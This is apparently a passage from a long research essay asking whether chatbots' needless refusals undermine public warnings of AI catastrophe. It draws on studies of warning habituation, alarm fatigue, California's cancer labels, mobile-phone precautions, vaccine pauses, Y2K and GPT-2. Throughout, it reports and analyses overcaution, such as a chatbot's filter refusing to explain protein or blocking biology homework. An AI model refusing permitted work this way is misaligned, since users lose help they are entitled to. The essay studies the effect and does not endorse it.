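After the task, participants rated their concern about the message they had seen. Ratings were higher for most of the security messages than for the duck or the score box, whether the message had come first or fifteenth. The score boxes changed what people did without obviously changing how dangerous they thought the messages were. This weakens the experiment as evidence for the claim about AI, because that claim is about belief.

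A follow-up, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and one brain-scan experiment. It suggests that people can be habituated to a security warning they have never seen before, even if they can consciously tell it apart from an ordinary notice. Giving the warning a different look or making people respond to it differently reduced the effect. Slight changes in appearance also led people to heed repeated warnings 20 percent more of the time, according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018).

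### Alarms on a children's ward

Hospitals have a much worse problem with needless warnings than chatbots do. In adult intensive care, devices sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% of them require no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Staff who hear so many can become slow to respond, which is known as alarm fatigue.

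Christopher Bonafide, a physician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and colleagues studied how quickly nurses respond to alarms, using 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. The children's monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which only 50, or about one in 235, required action, according to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review. The nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond.

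Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses responded in 1.2 minutes when an alarm indicated a potentially lethal heart rhythm. They responded in 5.5 minutes to children whose earlier alarms had needed action, and in 10.7 minutes to other children. The nurses seem to have been judging which alarms mattered rather than becoming numb to all of them. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to their response time, although earlier research had found that more needless alarms slowed nurses down.

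Alarm fatigue may build up over years. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones, and HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers as suggesting that long-term exposure matters more than short-term. Experienced nurses may also be better at telling which alarms can wait. The study had no quiet ward for comparison, so the 1.2-minute response to the gravest alarm might have been faster without the others. Even so, nurses who heard hundreds of needless alarms for every useful one still treated the gravest alarm differently. But nurses, unlike people reading about AI, are trained and obliged to respond.

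### California's cancer labels

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. It covers about 900 chemicals, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). Coffee shops have posted warnings because roasting the beans produces one of these chemicals.

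*Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019) compares California's Proposition 65 to a lookout who gives the same shout for a wolf and a puppy. A business must warn about a carcinogen if a lifetime of exposure would give more than one person in 100,000 cancer. Smoking is over 10,000 times as dangerous as a risk at that threshold. The standard warning in OEHHA's *Consumer Product Exposure Warnings* names a chemical and the type of harm but not the size of the risk.

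People who are new to the label seem to take it too seriously. In a 1988 survey described by Robinson and colleagues, people in Illinois, which had no such law, were asked about the label on a product such as breakfast cereal. Of them, 69% thought it signaled the same risk as the 1966 cigarette warning, and 35% rated the product more dangerous than a pack of cigarettes.

Robinson and colleagues expect people who see the label everywhere to start ignoring it and to pay less attention to other warnings too. They call the effect on other warnings reasonable speculation and did not measure it. They give the example of a mother who gives her child a hundred warnings, from looking both ways before crossing the street to never playing in puddles. If the puddle warning draws even a little attention away from the street warning, it may do more harm than good. This example is closer to the claim about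 AI than a tornado siren is, because the same person gives both the trivial and the serious warning.

The limited data from California don't suggest that people there have learned to ignore warnings in general. Budenz, Moser and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk*, used national surveys from 2017 to 2020 and found that 41.6% of Californians knew alcohol was linked to cancer, compared with 34.1% of people in other states. If decades of Proposition 65 labels had taught Californians to dismiss talk of cancer, their awareness should be lower than elsewhere. However, Californians may be more health-conscious, as Budenz and colleagues point out. Proposition 65 signs also mention alcohol specifically, so the result concerns the signs' own message rather than its effect on other warnings. A 2018 update to the signs had no detectable effect on awareness, but the surveys were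 too small to rule one out.

Californians who ignore a Proposition 65 warning label may have noticed it and concluded that it is there to prevent a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reports that private enforcers have filed more than 30,000 violation notices under the law since 1988, and that four successive attorneys general have accused them and their lawyers of preying on companies. A shopper who knows this could reasonably come to that conclusion.

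The labels can do good even when shoppers ignore them. The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025) reports that in interviews with companies, more than three-quarters said the law had prompted them to reformulate products. A safety classifier can likewise stop a dangerous request even if its users find it ridiculous. Contempt for a precaution matters more when it spreads to a message that works only if people believe it, such as a warning of catastrophe.

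### When one system's failure counts against others

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the best evidence on inference from one system to another. It reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total. In one, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the rest that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

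Longoni and colleagues found that people generalize one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize one person's failure to other people, a tendency they call algorithmic transference. They found it in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. It persisted when participants learned beforehand that 35% to 40% of calculations like the one in the study were wrong on average. The researchers favor the explanation that people see algorithms as similar to one another but see other people as individuals.

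Two of the experiments support this explanation. The gap between algorithms and people nearly disappeared when participants learned that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. And when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, participants rated an error as no more likely than when one person had failed and another was doing the job.

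These experiments all compare an algorithm's failure with a person's or a company's. None includes a group that read about no failure, so they can't show how much a failure reduces trust overall. They also involve clear-cut errors in government decisions, while users may disagree about whether a chatbot was wrong to refuse. Finally, participants predicted more errors of the same kind. By analogy, someone refused by one chatbot may expect another to refuse too, which is very different from doubting a forecast about superintelligence.

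The evidence on companies is less favorable to the claim. In another of the experiments, participants read about a failure by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. Ratings were higher for algorithms (5.14 on average) than for people (4.46) or brands (4.21). Longoni and colleagues also cite research finding that a scandal at one company spreads to its rivals more readily when the company is typical of its industry. Claude Fable 5 was unusually strict, so its refusals may have done little to change people's opinions of OpenAI or Google.

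Newer work also finds that distrust spreads between AI systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. It describes another experiment in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of all AI systems, and more morally concerned about them. They generalized less from a human's harmful behavior. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a chatbot's refusals lower trust in other companies.

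Distrust of AI systems in general could also make warnings about AI more believable. Refusals can weaken a warning only if they lead the public to distrust the people who give it.

### From a refusal notice to a public warning

Habituation to refusal notices should carry over only weakly to warnings of catastrophe. In the Batman experiment, the clearest carry-over was between two boxes that looked alike, in the same browser, within about five minutes. A refusal notice is a line of standard text in a chat window, whereas Coxon's warning was a personal statement about a resignation, made on a social network three months after Fable 5's launch.

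Coxon's post also drew a huge audience, whereas people habituated to warnings would be expected to stop paying attention. This is weak evidence against habituation, because most of that audience had probably never seen a Fable 5 refusal.

Habituation is a greater danger with warnings inside the chatbot. If the same warning box appears when a filter blocks biology homework and when the assistant is about to delete a user's files, people will get used to dismissing it and may lose their files. Developers can reduce this risk by making the serious warning look different and require a different response.

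Doubting a warning because of a needless refusal is more reasonable when the same company is responsible for both. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to have good or poor judgment. After the company warns of catastrophe, the listener would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the company's judgment is good and 5% if it is poor. The listener's overall estimate is therefore 12.5%. Then the company's chatbot refuses to explain protein. If companies with poor judgment are twice as likely to make such a mistake, the listener should lower the probability of good judgment from a half to a third, and the estimate of catastrophe from 12.5% to 10%.

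These figures are made up, but they show that the inference depends on how much more likely the listener thinks companies with poor judgment are to make the mistake. If the listener thinks 55% of companies with good judgment would make it, and 60% of those with poor judgment would, the estimate falls only to about 12.2%. A company can therefore protect its credibility by explaining why most of the requests blocked by even a careful filter for a rare danger are harmless. Further refusals should also count for less than the first, because they come from the same filter and the same decision about how strict to make it. Habituation, by contrast, grows with each repetition.

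Distrust caused by a chatbot's strict filters is most likely to carry over to AI warnings from people who work for the company that made it. Hubinger is in this position, as an employee of Anthropic, whose chatbot issues such refusals. Distrust is less likely to carry over to Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused it of recklessness. Someone annoyed by Anthropic's filters might even find a critic of the company more believable.

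A chatbot's refusal gives no reason to doubt people who had no part in it. They include Krueger, who works at a university, Yudkowsky, who was warning about extinction long before chatbots began refusing harmless questions, and academic scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and have no ties to AI companies. In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people generalized less from one person to another than from one algorithm to another, which also suggests that individual speakers are more likely to be judged separately.

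Independent speakers could still lose credibility if the public doesn't see them as independent. Longoni and colleagues base their explanation on a well-documented tendency to see outsiders as all alike, as people also do with other nationalities and professions. Someone who sees everyone in AI as one group might trust a professor in Montreal less because of Anthropic's filter. No experiment has measured how many people think this way.

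## What people infer from a visible precaution

A user whose question about protein triggers a filter might conclude that the danger is real, rather than that the company is too cautious. A company that turns away paying customers to stop its model from answering biology questions presumably believes the model could help someone make a weapon. If users reason this way, refusals should make warnings of catastrophe easier to believe, contrary to the claim that they weaken trust.

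No experiment appears to have tested whether overcautious chatbot refusals weaken trust in warnings of AI catastrophe. The closest research is on mobile phones, where health authorities have recommended precautions against an unproven danger. On average, those precautions made people slightly more concerned, and there is little evidence that they lowered trust. When regulators paused two COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, willingness to be vaccinated dipped but seems to have recovered. Supporters of the claim also cite pointless cleaning during the pandemic, but they seem to offer no evidence that it damaged trust.

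### Experiments on mobile phones

Mobile phones and phone masts give off radio waves. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence of harm, but many still recommend precautions such as using a headset. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) cites a count in which 20 of 35 countries gave such advice. *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (Timotijevic and Barnett, 2006) reports that the British government expected its precautions to reduce public concern.

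Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, found the reverse. In their first experiment, 246 people, mostly young, from the University of Innsbruck read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for electromagnetic fields. The text mentioned a public debate about the risks and said that the international commission on radiation protection considered current limits adequate. Some participants read only this text, while the others also read about one of three precautions: a recommendation to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some areas.

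People who read about a precaution felt more threatened. The difference was statistically significant for two of the precautions and just missed significance for the third. Before they read the text, the groups had given similar ratings to six other risks, such as smoking and nuclear power, so they were probably alike to begin with. Some versions included a sentence about scientists who doubted that current protection was sufficient, but it made no difference. This suggests that people may learn more from what authorities do than from an admission of doubt, although the researchers point out that one sentence may have been too weak a test.

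The second experiment, with 84 people, used a milder precaution, in which local authorities called for residents to be involved in choosing sites for masts. Perceived threat did not rise significantly, but people had less trust that the public's health was protected. This result best fits the claim about refusals, but it is weak evidence. Each group had only about 42 people, and the text described local authorities asking for caution just after the commission had called the limits adequate, so participants may have lost trust because the authorities seemed to disagree. Böhmert found only one other experiment that measured trust this way and lists it as finding no effect, though some papers cite it as finding a fall in trust.

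Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013), in *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, ran a much larger experiment with 3,902 university students in the social sciences and humanities from nine countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. Precautions raised perceived risk in some countries and formats but not in others, and the effects were weaker than in the earlier work. The results did not support the idea that precautions reduce concern.

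*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) pooled the experiments then available. (Boehmert is also spelled Böhmert.) Precautionary information raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations and that of masts by 0.17, or about a quarter of a point on a typical seven-point scale. With an effect this size, a random person who has read about a precaution will see more risk than a random person who hasn't about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

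Surveys in Britain seem to show a bigger reaction. In *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)*, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues (2007) asked a representative sample of 1,742 people about the advice in a government leaflet on mobile phones. For each piece of advice, 40% to 50% said it increased their sense of risk, while 20% to 30% said it reduced it, according to Böhmert. In a later study of 173 volunteers by Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, 50% to 60% reported more concern.

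These percentages probably overstate the effect. Neither study compared people who had received the advice with people who hadn't, and people are poor judges of what has changed their minds. In the smaller study, participants who said the advice had increased their concern were no more worried about mobile phones than the others, and no more inclined to change how they used their phones.

### Two failed replications

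The two largest recent experiments outside universities did not find the general rise in concern. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (2016), Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft randomly assigned 1,717 Australians to read one of five texts or none. Adding precautionary advice to a basic text about safety limits did not significantly raise any of three measures of perceived risk. They suggest that the earlier effect may be limited to students, or may have disappeared because they asked specifically about the danger of talking on the phone.

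For *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions in advance and tested 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. One group read basic information from a fictional national radiation agency, including a statement that there was no evidence of harm below legal limits. A second group also read how to reduce exposure to radiation from a phone. A third group read all of this and an explanation of how precaution, which covers possible dangers, differs from prevention, which covers proven ones. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

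| | Basic information | With simple advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if users take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if users take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

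Simple advice made people think phones were more dangerous for users who took no precautions. It also made them more confident that they could protect themselves, but it did not significantly change their worry or trust. The data are still compatible with a rise in worry of up to about 0.3 points, so they don't rule out an effect as small as the one in the pooled experiments. The finding on trust is more informative, because the averages were almost identical in a sample about 25 times as large as the one in which Wiedemann and Schütz found a fall.

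People who read the added explanation were significantly more worried than those who read only the basic information, although it was meant to calm them by making the advice seem less contradictory. In an Australian experiment, one text explained why the recommended measures worked. It raised belief in the measures from 4.64 to 5.06 out of 7, but it also raised the perceived danger of using a phone without them by about a third of a standard deviation. In both experiments the explanation also made the text longer, so people may have worried more simply because they spent more time on the subject.

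This complicates the advice to explain refusals. The experiments on chatbots found that explanations make users less dissatisfied with a refusal, but an explanation that discusses biological weapons may also make them more concerned about AI. A radiation agency would see that concern as an unwanted side effect, while someone who wants the public to take catastrophe seriously might welcome it.

Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why older and newer results differ. The older experiments often described measures that institutions take, such as stricter limits, while the newer ones mostly gave advice people could follow themselves. Advice gives people some control, while an official measure may make them feel dependent on other people's decisions. No experiment has compared the two directly, but if the explanation is right, the older experiments are the better guide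 to refusals, because users don't choose whether a filter applies.

Precautions can apparently make people feel slightly more at risk, and change what they do, without making them afraid. In Böhmert's experiments, precautionary advice did not make people more anxious or cause them to report more symptoms when they believed a nearby wireless antenna was on. He concludes that the rise in perceived risk is too small to have further effects. But he also describes an experiment by Cousin and Siegrist in which 54% of people who read a booklet containing precautions changed how they used their phones in the next two weeks, compared with 35% of those whose booklet left the precautions out.

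### The vaccine pauses of 2021

In spring 2021, authorities paused the use of two COVID-19 vaccines after reports of rare blood clots. These pauses were precautions against the product itself, like a company's restrictions on its own chatbot, whereas the influenza campaigns of 1976 and 2009 were meant to protect people from a disease. Because the pauses were public, researchers could compare people's attitudes before and after them.

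Seventeen European Union countries had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the European Medicines Agency declared it safe, and most of them resumed its use. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, used a survey that was already running in and around Luxembourg. Willingness to be vaccinated fell sharply in the days before the agency's statement, but people who answered just after it were substantially more willing than those who answered just before.

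Confidence did fall, but much of the loss was quickly reversible. The study can't separate the effects of the agency's statement and the governments' decision to resume, because the two came together. It also can't show how much of the earlier fall was due to the pauses and how much to the news of the clots, which would have frightened people even if no government had acted.

Comparing countries helps with the second problem. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compares countries that paused the vaccine with countries that didn't, and finds no significant difference in uptake afterward, either for AstraZeneca's vaccine or for all COVID-19 vaccines together. Use of AstraZeneca's vaccine fell relative to its rivals in both groups of countries. The paper concludes that regulators should be wary of skipping a justified safety investigation just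 to protect public confidence.

This is good evidence that pausing did a country little extra harm, but weaker evidence that the pauses did no harm at all, because people in countries that didn't pause could still read about them. If the news reduced confidence everywhere, the comparison would not show it. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, so a country could use every dose it had even if some people were no longer willing to take one.

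Some evidence suggests that the loss of trust was limited to AstraZeneca's vaccine. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research by Deiana and colleagues, who found that Italians switched from AstraZeneca's vaccine to Pfizer's after the suspension, especially in regions where people had searched more for side effects. Chatbot users can similarly switch to a less restrictive assistant.

The evidence from the American pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April is more mixed. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large online surveys. People who said the pause had made them less willing to get vaccinated were less inclined toward every COVID-19 vaccine, which suggests that doubts about one vaccine spread to the others. But many of them may already have been reluctant and found the pause a convenient reason. Among unvaccinated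 people as a whole, hesitancy was rising before and during the pause and leveled off after it, so the pause doesn't seem to have caused a wider collapse in confidence.

The effect on trust in regulators is harder to judge. In the American surveys, the pause had mixed effects on how people viewed the vaccine safety system, depending on how much they already trusted health authorities. The recovery around Luxembourg suggests that many people still believed the European agency when it reassured them, but it was national governments that had alarmed them by ordering the suspensions.

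Many people could not say what the precaution was for. About two-thirds of the American respondents had heard of the pause, and 44% of those named blood clots as the reason without prompting, or about 29% of everyone surveyed. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, also found that unvaccinated people did not fully understand the official messages. If so many people missed the reason for a pause that led the news, users who run into a chatbot's filter may well not know which danger it is meant to prevent.

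The pauses ended within days or weeks, when regulators announced whether the vaccine was safe enough to use. That gives regulators one advantage over chatbots, whose users are never told whether a refusal was justified.

### Thimerosal and hygiene theater

An earlier vaccine precaution may have done more harm. In July 1999 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, from childhood vaccines, although neither had evidence that it had hurt anyone. They also advised delaying the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers did not carry the virus, and some hospitals then stopped giving it even to newborns who were at risk. The immediate harm was therefore limited to hepatitis B vaccination, and it occurred partly because hospitals misapplied the advice.

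Many parents later came to believe that thimerosal caused autism, a link that large studies have not found. The fear that vaccines cause autism had already spread before the request, from a 1998 paper about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which never contained thimerosal. The request may have added to that fear, since parents could naturally ask why officials would remove something harmless. The precaution would then have acted as a signal of danger, as in the mobile phone experiments. But nobody seems to have measured parents' trust in regulators just before and just after the request, and national coverage for most childhood vaccines stayed high in the years that followed. The episode shows that a precaution can fail to reassure, but not how much distrust it caused.

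Supporters of the claim about refusals more often cite "hygiene theater", a term that became popular in 2020 for conspicuous measures that did little against COVID-19. For example, businesses kept scrubbing surfaces long after it was clear that the virus spread mainly through the air. Yitz's 2022 essay on refusals compares content filters to this kind of cleaning and asserts that the cleaning made people lose trust in public health institutions.

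The essay gives no data for that claim, and no study appears to isolate the effect. Trust in American health agencies did fall during the pandemic, but officials also reversed their advice on masks, schools stayed closed for months, and the response became a partisan fight. Any of these could have mattered more than disinfectant. Shops and restaurants did much of the cleaning on their own initiative, so customers who thought it silly had little reason to blame a health agency. Some customers probably found it reassuring, which is presumably one reason businesses kept doing it.

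A proper test would compare people who saw a lot of pointless cleaning with similar people who saw little, and ask both groups about later health warnings. Until someone runs that test, hygiene theater illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. The comparison with refusals is still useful for separating precautions that people consider excessive from those they consider useless. The vaccine pauses struck many people as excessive, but stopping a vaccine would clearly prevent its side effects.

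### When a refusal would alarm people

How people interpret a precaution depends partly on what they already believe. Timotijevic and Barnett held focus groups in London and Brighton, some of them with people who had protested against mobile phone masts. Learning about the government's precautions strengthened worries that some participants already had, but did not start anyone worrying. "It makes me think that we're right, then, with our concerns," said one protester. Others thought it contradictory to recommend caution while saying there was no evidence of risk.

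If chatbot users are similar, a blocked biology question will seem ominous to someone who already fears AI and ridiculous to someone who sees the chatbot as a glorified search engine. Refusals could then push people's opinions apart without changing the average, and a study that reported only the average would miss this. But the experiments don't fully support this idea. Böhmert found that precautionary advice mainly affected people who were not anxious by temperament. General anxiety is different from a belief in one particular danger, but the finding is a reason not to assume that only people who are already worried will react.

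People's reactions probably also depend on whether the measure looks capable of preventing the harm. In the Australian experiment, people who learned why the precautions worked saw more danger in going without them. By the same logic, a precaution that seems useless should cause little alarm. Blocking a request to make a virus more contagious looks like a sensible response to a serious danger, but blocking "What is protein?" doesn't, so a user who sees only the second refusal learns very little about whether the model is dangerous.

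A precaution can be more convincing when the organization giving the warning loses something by taking it. A radiation agency loses nothing by advising people to use a headset, but a company that blocks biology questions loses business to its rivals. That loss is some evidence that the company believes its own warnings, and it partly answers the suspicion that talk of catastrophe is a sales technique. But users notice their own inconvenience much more than the company's lost business, and they may suspect that the filter is there to prevent lawsuits, as a shopper in California might suspect of a cancer label. None of the mobile phone experiments varied who bore the burden of the precaution, so this part of the argument is untested.

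A silly refusal by a strict filter may therefore suggest both that a company is sincere and that its judgment is poor. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the company sincerely believes its warnings and, independently, a 50% chance that its judgment is good. The warnings deserve attention only if both are true, which has a probability of 25%. Now suppose a sincere company is twice as likely as an insincere one to adopt a strict filter, and a company with poor judgment is twice as likely as one with good judgment to let it block the protein question. After the refusal, the listener should put the chance of sincerity at 67%, of good judgment at 33%, and of both at 22%.

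These numbers are invented, but they show how the two inferences can nearly cancel out. A strict filter that made no ridiculous mistakes would raise the combined probability from 25% to 33%. A ridiculous refusal unrelated to catastrophe, such as declining to write a limerick, would give no evidence about the company's sincerity and would lower the probability to 17%. Whether refusals help or hurt the credibility of warnings could therefore depend on which refusals people notice, which is the main reason people's reactions to Fable 5's biology blocks are relevant.

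Even a user who takes a refusal as a sign of danger may conclude only that chatbots can help people make weapons, not that Coxon is right about self-improving AI. Participants in the mobile phone experiments answered questions about the same fields that the precautions were meant to limit, so the results can't show whether a precaution against one danger makes people more alarmed about another.

People also judge a precaution by what else the institution behind it does. Members of the focus groups doubted that the British government was being cautious about masts, because companies kept putting up more of them and the government had earned billions from selling licenses for mobile networks. Anthropic blocked biology questions in June 2026 and released a successor to the same model in September. A user who noticed both might conclude from the filter that the danger is real, and from the release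 that the company isn't very worried about it.

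## Large warnings that were followed by no disaster

People who have never had a chatbot refuse a request can still doubt warnings of AI catastrophe, because no catastrophe has happened and many of the warnings come from companies that sell AI. These explanations are older than the one about refusals. In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers were already mocking an AI company for raising an exaggerated alarm.

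Three famous warnings from outside AI are often cited as alarms that damaged trust, but there is little evidence that they did. The best evidence comes from the 2009 flu pandemic, when people also distrusted the vaccine and suspected the drug companies. Very few specific predictions of AI catastrophe have failed so far. The suspicion that companies profit from alarm is harder to answer, because a company can benefit from a warning that is true.

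### Swine flu in 1976

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American by December against a new strain of influenza, which experts feared might kill as many people as the flu of 1918. Vaccination began on October 1 and stopped on December 16, after statistics suggested that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis. By then the pandemic had not arrived, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. An estimated 500 of them, or about one in 80,000, developed the syndrome.

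UPI (2009) reports that, according to historians, the swine flu episode caused an enduring public backlash against mass vaccination. But in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study that the next health secretary commissioned, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) thought the effect on the general public was small and might even prove positive, since millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time. They admitted that "nobody has good information" on this.

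They were sure that doctors, journalists, members of Congress and officials remembered the campaign as a fiasco. This may explain the disagreement, because historians rely heavily on what such people write and say. It could also affect later warnings, which reach the public mostly through doctors and journalists.

Even if there was a backlash, it is weak evidence of how people respond to a failed warning, because the pandemic didn't come but the vaccine also seemed to have hurt people. Someone who refused the next vaccine may have feared being harmed by it rather than doubted the forecast. Klein recounts that some critics also accused the government of election-year fear-mongering. Neustadt and Fineberg rejected that charge and concluded that Ford wanted to protect public health. They blamed specialists who were overconfident on little evidence, and officials who committed themselves early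 without preparing to reconsider.

### The 2009 pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another swine flu, H1N1, on June 11, 2009. Governments bought huge amounts of vaccine, but much of it arrived too late for the worst of the outbreak. The disease proved much less serious than experts had expected, and many countries had vaccine left over. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and of conflicts of interest involving drug companies. The Council of Europe challenged the WHO's reliance on vaccines. *Vaccine Narratives and Public Health* treats this dispute as one about trust in public health bodies rather than in doctors.

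Bangerter, Krings and colleagues were surveying people in French-speaking Switzerland about bird flu in the spring of 2009 when H1N1 broke out. They questioned 602 of the same people again a year later and reported the results in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (2012). Trust fell for seven of the eight institutions in the survey. The WHO, drug companies and medical organizations lost the most trust, although the WHO remained one of the most trusted of the eight.

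In the second survey, half of the participants rated their trust in these institutions to deal with H1N1, and the other half rated their trust in them to deal with bird flu. The two groups gave similar answers, so the loss of trust apparently extended beyond the disease that had caused the controversy. This is some of the best evidence that a disputed warning can weaken trust in how the same institutions handle another danger. But both dangers were kinds of flu, and the study had no comparison group that had lived through the year without a pandemic. Trust in the food industry also fell, though the industry had no part in declaring the pandemic, which suggests that some of the decline was a general loss of trust.

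Experience in other countries suggests that the vaccine itself caused much of the trouble. In France, only 8% of the population got vaccinated, and people argued about the campaign's cost, its alarmist tone, advisers' conflicts of interest and the vaccine's safety, according to *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France*. Family doctors also resented being left out of the campaign. *Why do parents refuse childhood vaccination?*, a study from Finland, describes the campaign and its side effects as part of the collective memory of the Nordic countries. One vaccine used there raised the risk of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. Parents who remember this have a reason for distrust unrelated to a false alarm.

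Within the same few months in 2009 and 2010, the Israeli government asked people to get the H1N1 vaccine and to collect gas masks in case of a chemical attack. Velan, Boyko and colleagues (2013) report in *Analysis of public responses to preparedness policies* that a moderate number of people collected masks and hardly anyone complained, while very few got vaccinated and the vaccination request caused a major controversy. No chemical attack came, so a warning can go unfulfilled without causing a scandal. People may forgive an unnecessary precaution more easily when it is a small burden, and keeping a mask in a cupboard is less of a burden than putting a vaccine into the body.

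### Y2K and the prevention paradox

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s people warned that this fault, known as Y2K, could disable banks, power grids and hospitals. Programmers spent years repairing the software, governments spent billions, and the United Nations set up a center to coordinate the work. On January 1, 2000, almost nothing went wrong. People now cite Y2K as the classic example of a technological panic, and some commentators have asked whether fear of AI is another.

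Y2K may instead be an example of the prevention paradox, in which a warning looks like a false alarm because people heeded it. (Epidemiologists also use the term for a measure that greatly benefits a population but does little for any one person in it.) The more failures the repairs prevented, the less evidence there is that the repairs were needed.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, disaster follows 90% of the time when nobody acts and 5% of the time when people act. If it isn't real, nothing happens either way. When no disaster follows, the listener should lower the probability that the danger was real to about 9% if nobody acted, but only to about 49% if people did. In the second case, the lack of a disaster is almost no evidence of whether the warning was sound. The people who gave the warning can't claim it as a success either, since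 the probability has not gone up.

When people heed a warning and no disaster follows, they need other evidence to tell whether the warning was right. Programmers could confirm that the Y2K fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. How much damage it would have done is less certain. Skeptics point out that some countries did far less repair work and also had few problems, though those countries may have depended less on old software or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. No survey appears to have measured whether Y2K made people doubt later warnings.

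Vaccination doesn't explain why the flu warnings of 1976 and 2009 were followed by no disaster. In 1976, the feared pandemic had not come before vaccinations began, and the government had vaccinated only about a fifth of Americans when it stopped. In 2009, much of the vaccine arrived too late to explain why the pandemic was mild. Anyone who says that a warning worked has to show that the response could have prevented the disaster and came in time to do so.

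### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

The AI warning that people mock most often is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold GPT-2, a language model that wrote convincing paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives concerns about "malicious applications" as the reason and lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. It doesn't mention mass death or loss of human control, and it doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which critics remember the company using. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

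The reaction was scornful anyway. In a post reproduced by The Next Web, Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. The digital rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a model in stages, praised OpenAI's intentions in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Some of the fanfare came from the press. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought.

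OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over the following months, and the full model in November 2019. OpenAI reported at the time that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. But people rated the full model's text as barely more credible than text from the largest version already available (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made withholding the full model seem less worthwhile.

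The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm only in a limited sense. The harms that OpenAI listed didn't follow from this model in the months when people were watching for them, but the broader forecast, that language models would make fake and junk text easy to produce, was correct. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, by early 2026 the people who maintain the Linux operating system were calling the worthless machine-written security reports they received "AI slop".

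Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need precedents for handling high-stakes work and had to create them. So OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal for more dangerous models. A forum post called *Should we cry “wolf”?* illustrates the dilemma with a wolf the size of a chihuahua. Raising the alarm gives the villagers practice and a precedent for better defenses, but they may expect a big wolf and feel deceived when they see a small one. Similarly, many people remember OpenAI's warning about spam as a warning of doom.

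### Claude Mythos Preview

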